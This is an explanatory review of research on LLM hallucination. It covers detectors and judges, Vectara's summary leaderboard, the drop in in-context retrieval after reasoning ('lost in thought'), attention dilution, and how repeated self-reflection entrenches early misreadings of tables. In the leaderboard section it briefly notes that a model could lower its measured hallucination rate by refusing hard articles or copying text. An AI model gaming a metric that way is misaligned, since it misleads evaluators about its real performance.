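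The detector reached an F1 score of 76.6% on RAGTruth answers by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 and 81.8% on answers by the 13-billion-parameter version. F1 combines the share of hallucinated answers that the detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. The first score is less impressive than it looks because slightly more than half of the smaller model's answers contained hallucinations, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 68%. For the larger model, flagging every answer would give only about 57%.

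Other detectors of this type raise many false alarms. In Ding and colleagues' test, one called ReDeEP caught two thirds of the unfaithful sentences, but only about 20% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outside users can't apply it to closed models, and tracing every token is slow. Hu and colleagues tested only models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on leading models.

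### How well detectors agree with people

In FaithBench, most detectors were little better than guessing. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, and the open HHEM scored 52.0%. These results are now dated, and they were never typical, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose passages on which existing detectors disagreed. HHEM was one of the detectors used to choose them, which probably lowered its score. They also counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as clean, so a detector lost points for accepting the former or flagging the latter.

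Newer judges do considerably better. In Ding and colleagues' test, which used sentences from many of the same passages and excluded unclear cases, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 60.8% for MiniCheck, a trained scorer with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 still missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences, and 30% of its flags were wrong.

In the most recent comparison, from October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues (*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol against several "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts and write no text. On 2,675 RAGTruth outputs, GPT-6 Sol and a decision model from Perplexity both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, but their errors differed. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated outputs and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean ones, while the Perplexity model missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

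This difference matters a great deal to anyone using a judge to measure a hallucination rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a hallucination, and that both judges make mistakes as often as they did on RAGTruth. GPT-6 Sol would flag about 321 summaries and the Perplexity model about 65, giving measured rates of 32% and 6.5% when the true rate is 5%. Anyone using GPT-6 Sol to find errors would catch nearly all of them, but would also have to read hundreds of sound summaries.

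Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined two older collections of news summaries using GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two reviewers sided with the models in 43 of the 44 reviewed cases where both models had flagged a summary originally labelled consistent, and in 27 of the 40 where both had passed a summary originally labelled hallucinated. The reviewers were co-authors of the study and could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. They agreed with each other in 83% to 88% of cases before discussing them.

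People who label a whole summary may also overlook single errors. If one sentence out of three is unsupported, the summary fails under the strict rule that every sentence must be faithful, although its average score is 0.67. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five open models to score individual sentences in four collections and compared the results with human labels for whole summaries. In two collections, the human labels matched the average better than the strict rule, whichever model did the scoring. In the other two, this held for three of the five models. Some summaries that people had called faithful contained sentences that all five models flagged, and a manual check of 78 such sentences found that 61 were unfaithful. A detector that applies the strict rule correctly will therefore be marked wrong on some summaries when it is tested against labels like these.

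### How Vectara's leaderboard works

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. The original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles with a median length of roughly 217 words. As models improved, many bunched together at the top, and Vectara replaced the leaderboard with a harder version.

The current leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for a processor. Every model receives the same prompt, which asks for a concise summary based only on the passage, without inference or outside knowledge. Additions therefore break the instructions even when they are true. The summary must be no longer than 20% of the original. If a model can't summarise the text, it is supposed to reply with a set sentence saying so.

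Vectara's commercial version of HHEM then scores each summary:

- hallucination rate = summaries that score below 0.5 ÷ summaries the model wrote
- answer rate = summaries the model wrote ÷ all articles

The answer rate is included because a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing hard articles. Suppose two models each have 4 summaries flagged on the same 80 easy articles. One refuses the 20 hard articles and gets a hallucination rate of 5%. The other attempts them, has 6 more summaries flagged, and gets 10%. Only the first model's answer rate of 80% shows that it skipped the hard articles. Vectara's list of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

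Neither number measures whether a summary is useful. Tamber and colleagues note that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying parts of the article. The leaderboard lists the average length of each model's summaries but does not adjust the hallucination rate for length.

The articles are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking which summaries HHEM flagged and whether it was right. Vectara sells both HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is common and that HHEM can measure it. But its own researchers have published some of the least flattering results about HHEM. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten FaithBench models by the human labels, counting all three kinds of hallucination, and compared this ranking with the original leaderboard. The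 leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, and FaithJudge put 6 in the wrong order.

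## Why copying from the source gets harder after a stretch of reasoning

A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it quotes a figure from a table. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) tested whether this makes the quotation less reliable. They measured in-context retrieval, the ability to find information in the supplied context and reproduce it. Five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did much worse when they had to solve a maths problem first. Whitecross and Rahimi call this drop "lost in thought".

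### A lookup with a maths problem in front of it

Each prompt contained a long list that paired whole numbers (the keys) with strings of ten random characters (the values), for example 1837 with AEgkZzAgQw. In the direct task, the prompt named a key and asked for its value. In the combined task, the prompt replaced the key with a maths problem whose solution was the key. The models could not have guessed the values or remembered them from training, so a right answer had to come from the list.

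The accuracies below are averages over prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. "Key supplied" is a follow-up test on the combined task, described in the next section. "Extra tokens" means how much more reasoning a model wrote on the combined task than on the direct one.

| Model | Direct task | Combined task | Key supplied | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% | 1,264 |
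| ProLong-8B | 79.5% | 7.7% | 22.2% | 91 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% | −1,973 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% | 828 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 53.2% | 236 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% | 393 |

Every model's score dropped, even though they all solved the maths problems reliably at all lengths. ProLong is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, so too little training on long texts is unlikely to be the cause. With prompts of 64K to 128K tokens, scores were low on both the direct and combined tasks. Llama-3.1-8B got 25.5% on the direct task and 2.2% on the combined one, and Qwen3-8B with thinking on got 37.0% and 14.9%.

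### Supplying the right key

A model might fail the combined task because it loses track of the key while reasoning, or because it cannot turn "the answer is 2880" into the exact form of the entry. Whitecross and Rahimi ruled out both explanations with an injection test. For each model and length, they took 200 traces with a correct maths solution and used Google's Gemma 3 27B to find the point where the model began to look up the value. They cut the trace there and added a short passage that restated the key and copied the start of the entry exactly from the list. The model only had to continue with the value.

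Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 40.7% of the time, about half its score on the direct task. The help did not improve Qwen3-8B's score with thinking on. Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the models can mostly identify what to look up, and that the main problem is copying it from the context after reasoning.

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to solve a maths problem and look up the answer, 2880, as a key in a list of more than 200 rows. It solved the problem and wrote that it would scan the keys. It then wrote out over 250 keys from memory, without their values. The first three matched the top of the list and the last two matched the bottom. The model then wrote "Wait, I see key 2880 here" and gave the value as aNdVypRo8F, but the correct value begins with oWI.

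In the injected version, Whitecross and Rahimi cut the trace before the model could write out the keys, and supplied "2880," as the start of the row. The model again wrote aNdVypRo8F, so its long list of keys can't have caused the mistake. The published example omits most of the rows, so readers can't check whether the false value belongs to another key. It probably does, because a model inventing ten random characters would be unlikely to produce the same ten twice after different text.

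If so, the model was copying accurately from the wrong row. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes copying as both selecting a source and transferring its content, and the injection test does not separate the two. The prefix "2880," gives the model the string to match, but the model still has to attend to the one place in the list where the match occurs. In the table-layout experiments described earlier, most wrong answers were also real values from other cells.

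### More reasoning did not mean a bigger drop

The table does not show accuracy falling as the reasoning gets longer, although the name "lost in thought" suggests that it would. ProLong wrote only 91 extra tokens and lost 90% of its accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B wrote 1,264 and lost 66%. Qwen3-8B wrote more extra tokens with thinking on than with thinking off, but it lost less accuracy and scored higher on the combined task.

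R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, wrote almost 2,000 fewer tokens on the combined task than on the direct one, yet its accuracy nearly halved. Reasoning models write a trace even for a simple lookup, so the direct task does not show how accurate they are without reasoning. A better comparison is Qwen3-8B on the direct task with thinking off and on. Turning thinking on lowered its accuracy from 82.2% to 72.9%, a far smaller drop than most in the table.

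In some of the failures, the model never attempted the lookup, rather than copying incorrectly. After solving the maths problem, R1-Distill-Llama-8B attempted the lookup only 41% of the time, and ProLong 66% of the time. The other models nearly always attempted it.

The combined task might also be harder than the direct one because the model works out the key only after reading the whole list. In some of the direct prompts, the key came before the list. Since a transformer processes text from left to right, its internal representation of each row could then reflect whether the row matched the key. Lacking the key at that stage might make the lookup harder even if working it out took a single token, which could help explain ProLong's collapse after so little reasoning. The averages combine direct prompts with the key before the list and after it, so they don't show how much the key's position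 matters.

### When reasoning helps a model find things

In other tasks, reasoning greatly improves in-context retrieval. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered 1 to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. They tested 12 sets of open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, median accuracy on the shortest passages fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and zero with twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy across all counts and lengths in all 12 sets, by 28 to 63 percentage points.

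With reasoning, the models listed the records one by one. Just before each item, some parts of the attention mechanism in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B gave the next record more weight than all the other records combined. Without reasoning, the models spread their attention over all the records at once and got an imprecise count.

Each step can still fail, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of records, as it does with the number of facts in a summary. If a model misses each record with probability γ, independently of the others, it finds all N with probability (1 − γ)^N. Shan and colleagues use this formula to explain why reasoning does worse in longer passages, where each lookup is a little less reliable. For instance, the reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B counted five records correctly 96.7% of the time in passages of 1,000 tokens, but 70% in passages of 20,000.

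The two studies are consistent if the effect depends on the kind of reasoning. A model that counts records goes back to the source at every step and writes down what it finds. In Whitecross and Rahimi's combined task, the reasoning is unrelated to the list, and the model looks up the list only at the end. The tasks also differ in how exact the model must be, since it can count a record without reproducing it exactly, but a single wrong character makes a copied random string wrong. A model adding up the figures for the northern shops will probably do better if it quotes each row as it goes than if it plans the calculation at length and looks up the figures last.

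### How a growing trace dilutes attention

The most common explanation for such failures is dilution. Attention weights add up to 1 at each position, so the source has to share them with everything the model has written since. If attention were uniform, with equal weight on every token, a source of P tokens would get this share after t generated tokens:

share of the source = P ÷ (P + t)

A table of 2,000 tokens would hold 80% of the attention after 500 generated tokens and 20% after 8,000.

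Real attention is far from uniform, and a selective model can resist dilution. A token's attention weight is proportional to e raised to its score. To get half of the weight against 2,500 other tokens with equal scores, the right cell needs a score 7.8 higher than theirs, because e^7.8 is about 2,500. Against 10,000 others, it needs a lead of 9.2, so increasing the lead by 1.4 makes up for a context four times as long. If the lead stays at 7.8, the cell's share drops from 50% to 20%.

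The same arithmetic suggests that dilution was not the main cause of the drop in the lookup experiment. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the 393 extra tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in thinking mode would lower the prompt's share of uniform attention by at most 9 percentage points, and ProLong's 91 would lower it by about 2. With a prompt of 32,000 tokens, even Llama-3.1-8B's 1,264 extra tokens would lower it by only 4 points. Attention in trained models often favours recent text, so the prompt may lose more attention than this, but dilution would have to work very differently from the simple formula to explain why ProLong lost nine tenths of its accuracy.

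### How fast a prompt's influence fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading directly in small open models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two prompts that differed slightly, such as in whether it was raining or snowing in Paris, and followed both with the same human-written passage. Xiang then compared the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network) at points along the passage. Since the passage was the same, any difference between the hidden states had to come from the prompts.

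The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Once t is much larger than the prompt's length, uniform attention alone would give an α of 1. In the trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in all but the first layers. With an α of 0.6, the difference falls to about a fifth when t grows sixteenfold, for example from 64 tokens to 1,024. In the smallest model, the difference between two unrelated sentences shrank at the same rate as the difference between two sentences that varied by one word.

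A prompt can influence later text directly, when the model attends to the prompt, or indirectly, when it attends to later tokens that already carry information from the prompt. Xiang calls the indirect route relay. Relay is strong in untrained networks, where α is only about 0.2 to 0.5. It weakens early in training, so the prompt's influence fades faster in trained networks.

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference. For prompts of at most P tokens and a model with L layers, the difference after t tokens is no larger than

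C × P × (L + ln t)^(L − 1) ÷ t

The division by t comes from the prompt's shrinking share of attention. The logarithm comes from relay, which can add one logarithmic factor in each layer after the first. C depends on the model and can grow exponentially with its depth, which makes the limit far too loose to be useful at realistic lengths. In the trained version of Pythia-160m, the limit would have no effect until the text was more than ten million times as long as the prompt. The theorem therefore does not predict the measured values of α, and they don't contradict it. The proof also assumes that certain internal quantities stay well away from zero, which Xiang checked only for the texts in the study.

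To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores by just enough to cancel the shrinkage under uniform attention. In the last layer measured in Pythia-160m, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt's influence lasted much longer. The same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage lowered α only to 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to cause much of the fading in this model. Boosting the prompt also made the model noticeably worse at predicting the passage, so the test does not show that a model should always attend more to its prompt.

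These results are limited evidence about tables. The passages came from Wikipedia and were unrelated to the prompts, so the models had no reason to refer back to the prompts, whereas a reasoning trace about a table keeps giving the model reasons to refer back to the table. Most of the prompts were also only about 30 tokens long. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 2,000-token table would keep most of its share for much longer. Xiang tested only pretrained models, and names as an open question whether the results hold after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot or a reasoning model.

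What the model writes can also carry information forward. When Xiang let the models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text after 512 tokens, with 81% to 84% accuracy, but could no longer identify which of two details the prompt had contained. A figure from a table can persist in the same way if the model writes it down, whether or not it is the right one.

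### Why attention weights can mislead

Many studies estimate how much a model uses its source by adding up the attention weights on it. Xiang found that these weights matched the measured fading only during a short phase early in training. Before that phase, the weights did not reflect information that arrived by relay. Afterwards, much of the weight went to "attention sinks", such as the first token of the prompt, which attract attention but carry little information about its content.

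A model can also copy correctly while paying little attention to the table if that attention falls on the right cell, and a model that pays the table a lot of attention might be looking at the wrong row. Attention is not the only thing that affects performance. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) cites an experiment in which long contexts lowered performance even when the models retrieved the relevant text perfectly, including in an artificial setting that forced them to attend to nothing else. Researchers therefore get stronger evidence by changing something in the model or its input and observing what happens to the answers.

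### Attention heads that copy

Each layer of a language model runs several attention computations in parallel, called attention heads, and some of them specialise in copying. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) traces this finding to induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying what followed similar text earlier. If "Alder Street" appears in the shop table and again in the trace, an induction head makes "North", the next cell in the table, more likely to follow. The injection test should have suited these heads, because it repeated the start of the row exactly.

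Retrieval heads do similar work over long contexts. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that these make up 1% to 2% of all heads, and examine how they behave when Qwen3-8B fails. The model had to follow a path through a list of links between points, with exactly one correct link at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% by attention, but the weight they put on it fell sharply, along with accuracy.

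Ye and colleagues conclude that the heads still identify the right text but that their signal becomes diluted. But the top 5% is a generous standard, because in a list of 1,000 links it includes 50, and the model needs one. The longer lists also contained more links that looked like the right one, so dilution and confusion increased together. Ye and colleagues varied the length of the supplied context, not the length of the reasoning, so their result shows how copying can fail but not that a long trace causes the failure.

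Shan and colleagues tested such heads by switching some of them off. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B's counts changed by 54.5% on average when they disabled the heads that attended most to the records, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%, so the answers depend on these heads in both models.

### Distraction by the model's own words

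Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the reasoning distracts the model by filling the context with text related to what it needs to copy. In the example with key 2880, the maths produced 2560, 256 and 2816, which look much like keys. A trace about the four shops would be full of shop names and sales figures, including totals and wrong figures. Unlike dilution, distraction could reduce accuracy after very few tokens, so it fits the lookup results better. But it remains a guess. To test it, they would have had to replace the reasoning with the same amount of unrelated text and see whether accuracy recovered.

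*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) does show that earlier reasoning can hurt later work. It had models solve several unrelated competition maths problems in a row and scored only the last one. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when given it alone. In the models whose attention the researchers could examine, the middle and later layers put 10% to 16.5% of their attention on the earlier problems while solving the last, even though the earlier problems couldn't help.

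Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus held up better in the same test, but because of the cost they were given only the single problem and the series of four. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of tokens, which is more likely when it has several problems to solve, so part of the decline may not be due to distraction. The test also measured problem solving rather than copying from a source.

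Models also copy text from the source into their reasoning traces. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-token sequences in a trace that also appeared in the prompt, using maths questions in long contexts. The seven models tested kept copying as their prompts grew. With prompts of 8K tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for a Claude model to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64K, it was 29.7% for Claude and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Copying can help by bringing the right passage closer to the answer, as it does when a model lists records to count them, but it can also surround that passage with irrelevant ones.

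The model's internal query may also drift as the trace grows. *GeoReason* (2026), which is about marking areas in satellite images, distinguishes this drift from the competition between reasoning and image for attention. In this drift, the representation that is supposed to match the relevant part of the image can shift away from it. A query for a table entry could change in a similar way, gradually going from "Alder Street's figure for 2025" to "Alder Street's figure". The injection test restated the key just before the lookup, which should have corrected much of this drift, yet accuracy stayed low.

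### What the model already knows

With real documents, a model can also answer from what it learned in training. For example, if a report gives a well-known company's revenue, the model may instead give the previous year's figure, which it learned in training. This cannot explain the lookup results, because the model could not have learned those random strings in training, but it may well add to the errors in ordinary use.

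Interpretability research offers only indirect evidence on this point. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* distinguishes between identifying an entity and copying its exact name from the prompt. A model can identify an entity from surrounding clues without copying its name. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which researchers changed a model's internal representation of an entity's familiarity, which altered the model's later attention and its answers. This suggests how prior knowledge could draw attention away from the source. Neither finding shows that the influence of prior knowledge grows as a reasoning trace gets longer.

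### The same problem with images

The clearest evidence that models stop using their source as they reason comes from models that read images. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested QVQ-72B-Preview, an open 72-billion-parameter model, on maths questions about pictures. They left out the 31% of questions that it could answer from the text alone. On the rest, they interrupted the reasoning at different points, removed the image and let the model finish.

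The model answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when it had the image throughout its reasoning, and still answered 40.9% correctly when Sun and colleagues removed the image halfway through. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The model's attention to the image also declined as it reasoned. Sun and colleagues call this visual forgetting.

The small loss at the halfway point shows that the model made little use of the image in the second half of the trace, so it would rarely have caught a length it had copied wrongly in the first half. The result does not prove that the model forgot anything it still needed, since someone who has copied the lengths off a diagram can finish the calculation with the diagram covered.

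Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with the models they were trained from. All eight did worse on tests of what was in a picture. In one case, a reasoning model counted three people where there were four. The extra training itself could explain part of this drop, so Liu and colleagues also lengthened the reasoning traces of the same models by adjusting their hidden states. Longer traces came with less attention to the image and more to the words of the question. Accuracy usually rose at first and then fell, and it peaked at shorter lengths for questions about what a picture shows than for maths. Removing the content of the reasoning also made the models worse.

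The loss of attention appears reversible. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that attention to the image fell to negligible levels during reasoning but jumped as soon as the researchers showed the image again or inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back". *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) describes the same decline in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, whose attention moved from the image to its own reasoning. *Remember-R1*, from August 2026, still calls visual forgetting a key weakness of models that read images. But it also says that longer reasoning improves results on some hard tests, including those of document understanding.

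Dilution is a more plausible explanation here than in the lookup experiment. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that the number of image tokens stays fixed while the text keeps growing. Sun and colleagues add that text-only models often restate key phrases such as "triangle ABC", which keeps them recent in the context, whereas nothing in ordinary reasoning repeats the image. A table supplied as text is safer than a scanned one, because the model can copy a row into its trace word for word. With a scanned table, the model has to turn each cell into text before it can repeat it, and a misread cell goes into the trace as ordinary text.

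## What repeated self-reflection does to an early misreading

Yang and colleagues observed that when a reasoning model misreads a table, it often repeats its first referencing error, relying more on its own text than on the table. This happens even though the table stays in its context and the model can keep checking it until its budget runs out.

Once a model has wrongly written that Alder Street sold 410 in 2025, it can find that figure in its own sentence more easily than it can find the right one in the table, where it has to match a row and a column among similar numbers. Each check that relies on the sentence repeats 410 in the context and adds a remark that the sum is right.

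The final answer also draws on the trace. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, examined attention in three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters as they answered school maths questions. In correct solutions, the model's attention usually moved forward through the trace as it wrote the answer, and kept returning to key passages such as the conditions of the problem, the reflections and the conclusions. Human annotators saw this pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B and in only 3 of 26 incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues measured only how attention was spread within the trace, so their results don't show how much attention went to the question itself. The same pattern would also carry a misread value into the answer if the trace had repeated that value in its conclusions.

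### A skipped row that survived three checks

In an example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table of 20 results by British track cyclists. There are 17. The model went through the table writing down each result's row number and placing, but it skipped the sixteenth row, Chris Hoy's sprint win on 30 October 2009, so its list had 19 rows and 16 first places. The row above, for Victoria Pendleton's sprint win on the same day, is identical except for the rider's name, which may be why the model skipped Hoy's.

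The model then wrote, "Wait, maybe I miscounted earlier," and wrote out the 16 first places from its list. It then wrote that the table had 19 rows, which is false but matches its list. It renumbered the rows from 0 to 18, went through them again and got 16. After one more "Wait", it produced the same list a fourth time and gave 16 as its final answer.

Each check tested something, such as the counting or the numbering, but none tested whether the list matched the table. By the second check, the model was treating the length of its faulty list as a fact about the table.

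After a model writes "let me check each row," it may take the next number from its earlier list instead of the table, so what looks like a second reading can be a copy of the first.

The text a model writes during a check gives some indication of whether it is returning to the table or relying on its first list. If it quotes the date, event and rider for every row, it must take much of that from the table, so it has a better chance of noticing a missing row. The checks in the cycling example contain only row numbers and placings, all of which were already in the first list. A more direct test would be to remove the table after the first list and see whether the later checks change, much as Sun and colleagues removed images partway through the reasoning. Even a model that returns to the table may copy the wrong value because of the drop in retrieval known as lost in thought.

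The example from Yang and colleagues shows how a model repeats its first error, but they don't report how often this happens, and they tested only open models.

### How often reflection changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted how often reflection changes an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1), on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked each place where a trace reached a possible answer, and they treated the text between each answer and the next as a reflection. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of 426 marked answers.

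Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The gain in accuracy is more informative than the 90%, because a model that confirms a right answer has done nothing wrong. If a model's first answer were wrong on 30% of problems, for example, a gain of 3.5 points would mean that reflection corrected about one wrong answer in nine, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones.

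These results may not apply to tables. Kang and colleagues don't count a correction as reflection if the model makes it before reaching any answer, so they miss cases where a model notices early that it has used the wrong column. But reflection might correct misreadings even less often than mistakes in maths. A model can often check a maths answer by a different method, such as putting the solution back into the equation, whereas it usually notices a misread cell only if it reads the cell again.

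Traces with a lot of reflection seem to be useful as training data. Kang and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on correct traces cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth. With the same number of training tokens, the longest traces gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3.

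### Errors that a model avoids when asked separately

A model that can't find its mistake by rereading its trace may still get the same point right if it starts afresh. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 solve 2,500 maths problems. Whenever the final answer was wrong, a larger model looked for the faulty step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model rewrote it as a separate question and asked the original model.

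In nearly 70% of the failed traces, the model made a factual error but gave the correct fact when asked about it separately. For the version of Qwen3 without a long reasoning trace, these cases made up 22.8% of all 2,500 problems. In another 7.1%, the faulty step conflicted with its context, and in 3.8% the model also got the fact wrong when asked separately. The share of that version's failures in which the model gave the correct fact separately depends on the judge. It was 68% in the main analysis and about 59% with a different large model as judge.

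Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled the models, but their test doesn't quite show this. A model that gets a fact right nine times out of ten will usually get it right on a second attempt, whatever the context. A short question about a single fact is also easier than getting the same fact right in the middle of a problem. To separate these explanations, they would have needed to have the model retry the step with the original reasoning still in context and compare the results.

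They do have other evidence that irrelevant context can cause errors. When they added conditions that didn't affect the solution to the questions, accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points on simple maths problems and by 6 to 8 points on two harder sets. But in that experiment the distraction was in the question, not in the model's own reasoning.

None of these problems came with a document, so "context" here means the trace. But the result suggests checking the shop answer by giving the model the table again in a new conversation and asking only for Alder Street's 2025 figure. The model would then not have the wrong 410 from the trace to copy.

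### An audit of false claims

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, followed individual false claims through long reasoning traces. They took their questions from Requests for Comments, the documents that define internet protocols, so they could check each claim against a fixed text. In one group of 439 questions, the premises were true but the model consistently answered wrongly from memory. In another group of 484, each question contained about three false statements, and the model gave a hallucinated answer. They compared both groups with 500 questions that the model answered correctly.

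| Average per trace | Right answers | Wrong from memory | Wrong after false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1,029 | 1,409 | 1,173 |
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.73 | 7.01 |
| Reflections | 4.40 | 9.33 | 7.12 |
| Repetitions of each key claim | 1.31 | 1.42 | 2.06 |

Traces that went wrong by relying on memory averaged 9.33 reflections, more than twice the 4.40 in traces with right answers. This is partly because the wrong traces were longer, but they also had more reflections per 1,000 tokens (about 6.6, compared with about 4.3).

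Lu and colleagues argue that reflection strengthened the false claims. The counts of repeated claims support this better for errors from false premises than for errors from memory. When the model was wrong from memory, it repeated its key claims hardly more often than when it was right. It also corrected 42% of its own false claims and rejected another 13%. Reflection therefore caught many errors, but too few to make the answer correct.

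When questions contained false premises, the model corrected or rejected 74% of the false statements and still gave a hallucinated answer. In some traces, it identified a premise as false and then invented further "facts" that fitted the premise. It consistently rejected the error in only 92 of the 863 questions with false premises. These traces averaged 1,254 tokens, slightly more than the traces that went wrong, so longer reasoning was not always a sign of error.

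Detectors that use consistency as a sign of truth can also miss errors that a model repeats. Some of the false traces varied less in meaning than true ones because the model kept repeating the same claim.

Lu and colleagues then edited faulty traces at one of three points and let the model continue. It accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the false outcome. Earlier edits had more effect than later ones. In some cases the model used a correction but kept other errors or added new ones, which is not surprising given that an average faulty trace has about seven false claims. When they put errors into sound traces instead, some reached the answer, while the model dropped others along the way.

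The study does not show that reflection does the same to a misread table, because the false claims came from the model's memory or from the question, and the model had no document to check them against. Hard questions could also cause both the reflection and the error, since an unsure model may check more and still be wrong even if the checking does no harm. Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more on easier maths problems, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they counted only reflections after a first answer, while Lu and colleagues looked at the whole trace.

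### Several rounds of reflection on table questions

*Do Androids Question Electric Sheep?* (Ma, 2025), an ACL workshop paper, directly tested repeated reflection on tables using DeepSeek-V3, a large open chat model. The model assessed the question and drafted a solution, then compared the solution with the question and the table and marked it as certain or doubtful. If the solution was marked doubtful, the model started again, for up to three rounds.

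Ma used financial questions (TAT-QA), questions about Wikipedia tables (WikiSQL), and claims to check against Wikipedia text and tables (FEVEROUS) or tables from scientific papers (SEM-TAB-FACTS). After reading the failures, Ma wrote guidelines against bad habits such as needless doubt, and reran the test with the guidelines in the prompt. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | Up to three rounds | One round, guidelines | Up to three rounds, guidelines |
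|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA | 58.0 | 54.6 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| WikiSQL | 85.6 | 68.8 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| FEVEROUS | 74.6 | 52.1 | 58.7 | 55.2 |
| SEM-TAB-FACTS | 83.3 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

Without guidelines, reflection lowered three of the four scores, two of them by a lot, but raised the fourth by almost 7 points. With guidelines, one round beat three rounds on every test except SEM-TAB-FACTS, where the difference was tiny.

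The scores for each round come from a group version, in which five copies of the model played philosophers, reflected individually and then discussed their answers. This version also included the guidelines.

| Round | TAT-QA | WikiSQL | FEVEROUS | SEM-TAB-FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2 | 87.2 | 73.0 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 65.4 | 85.8 | 43.2 | 90.3 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 85.6 | 30.9 | 89.3 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 85.4 | 52.1 | 89.7 |
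| 5 | 66.6 | 85.5 | 59.9 | 89.1 |
| 6 | 66.1 | 85.0 | 59.8 | 88.7 |

Scores were highest in the first round on all four tests. On three of them, they later fell by at most about 2.4 points, and some of that may be chance. On FEVEROUS, accuracy fell to 30.9% by the third round, well below the 47.0% that Ma gives for random guessing. The group must have moved systematically towards wrong verdicts to score that low. An automatic search had selected the evidence, so perhaps the models came to doubt evidence that was sufficient.

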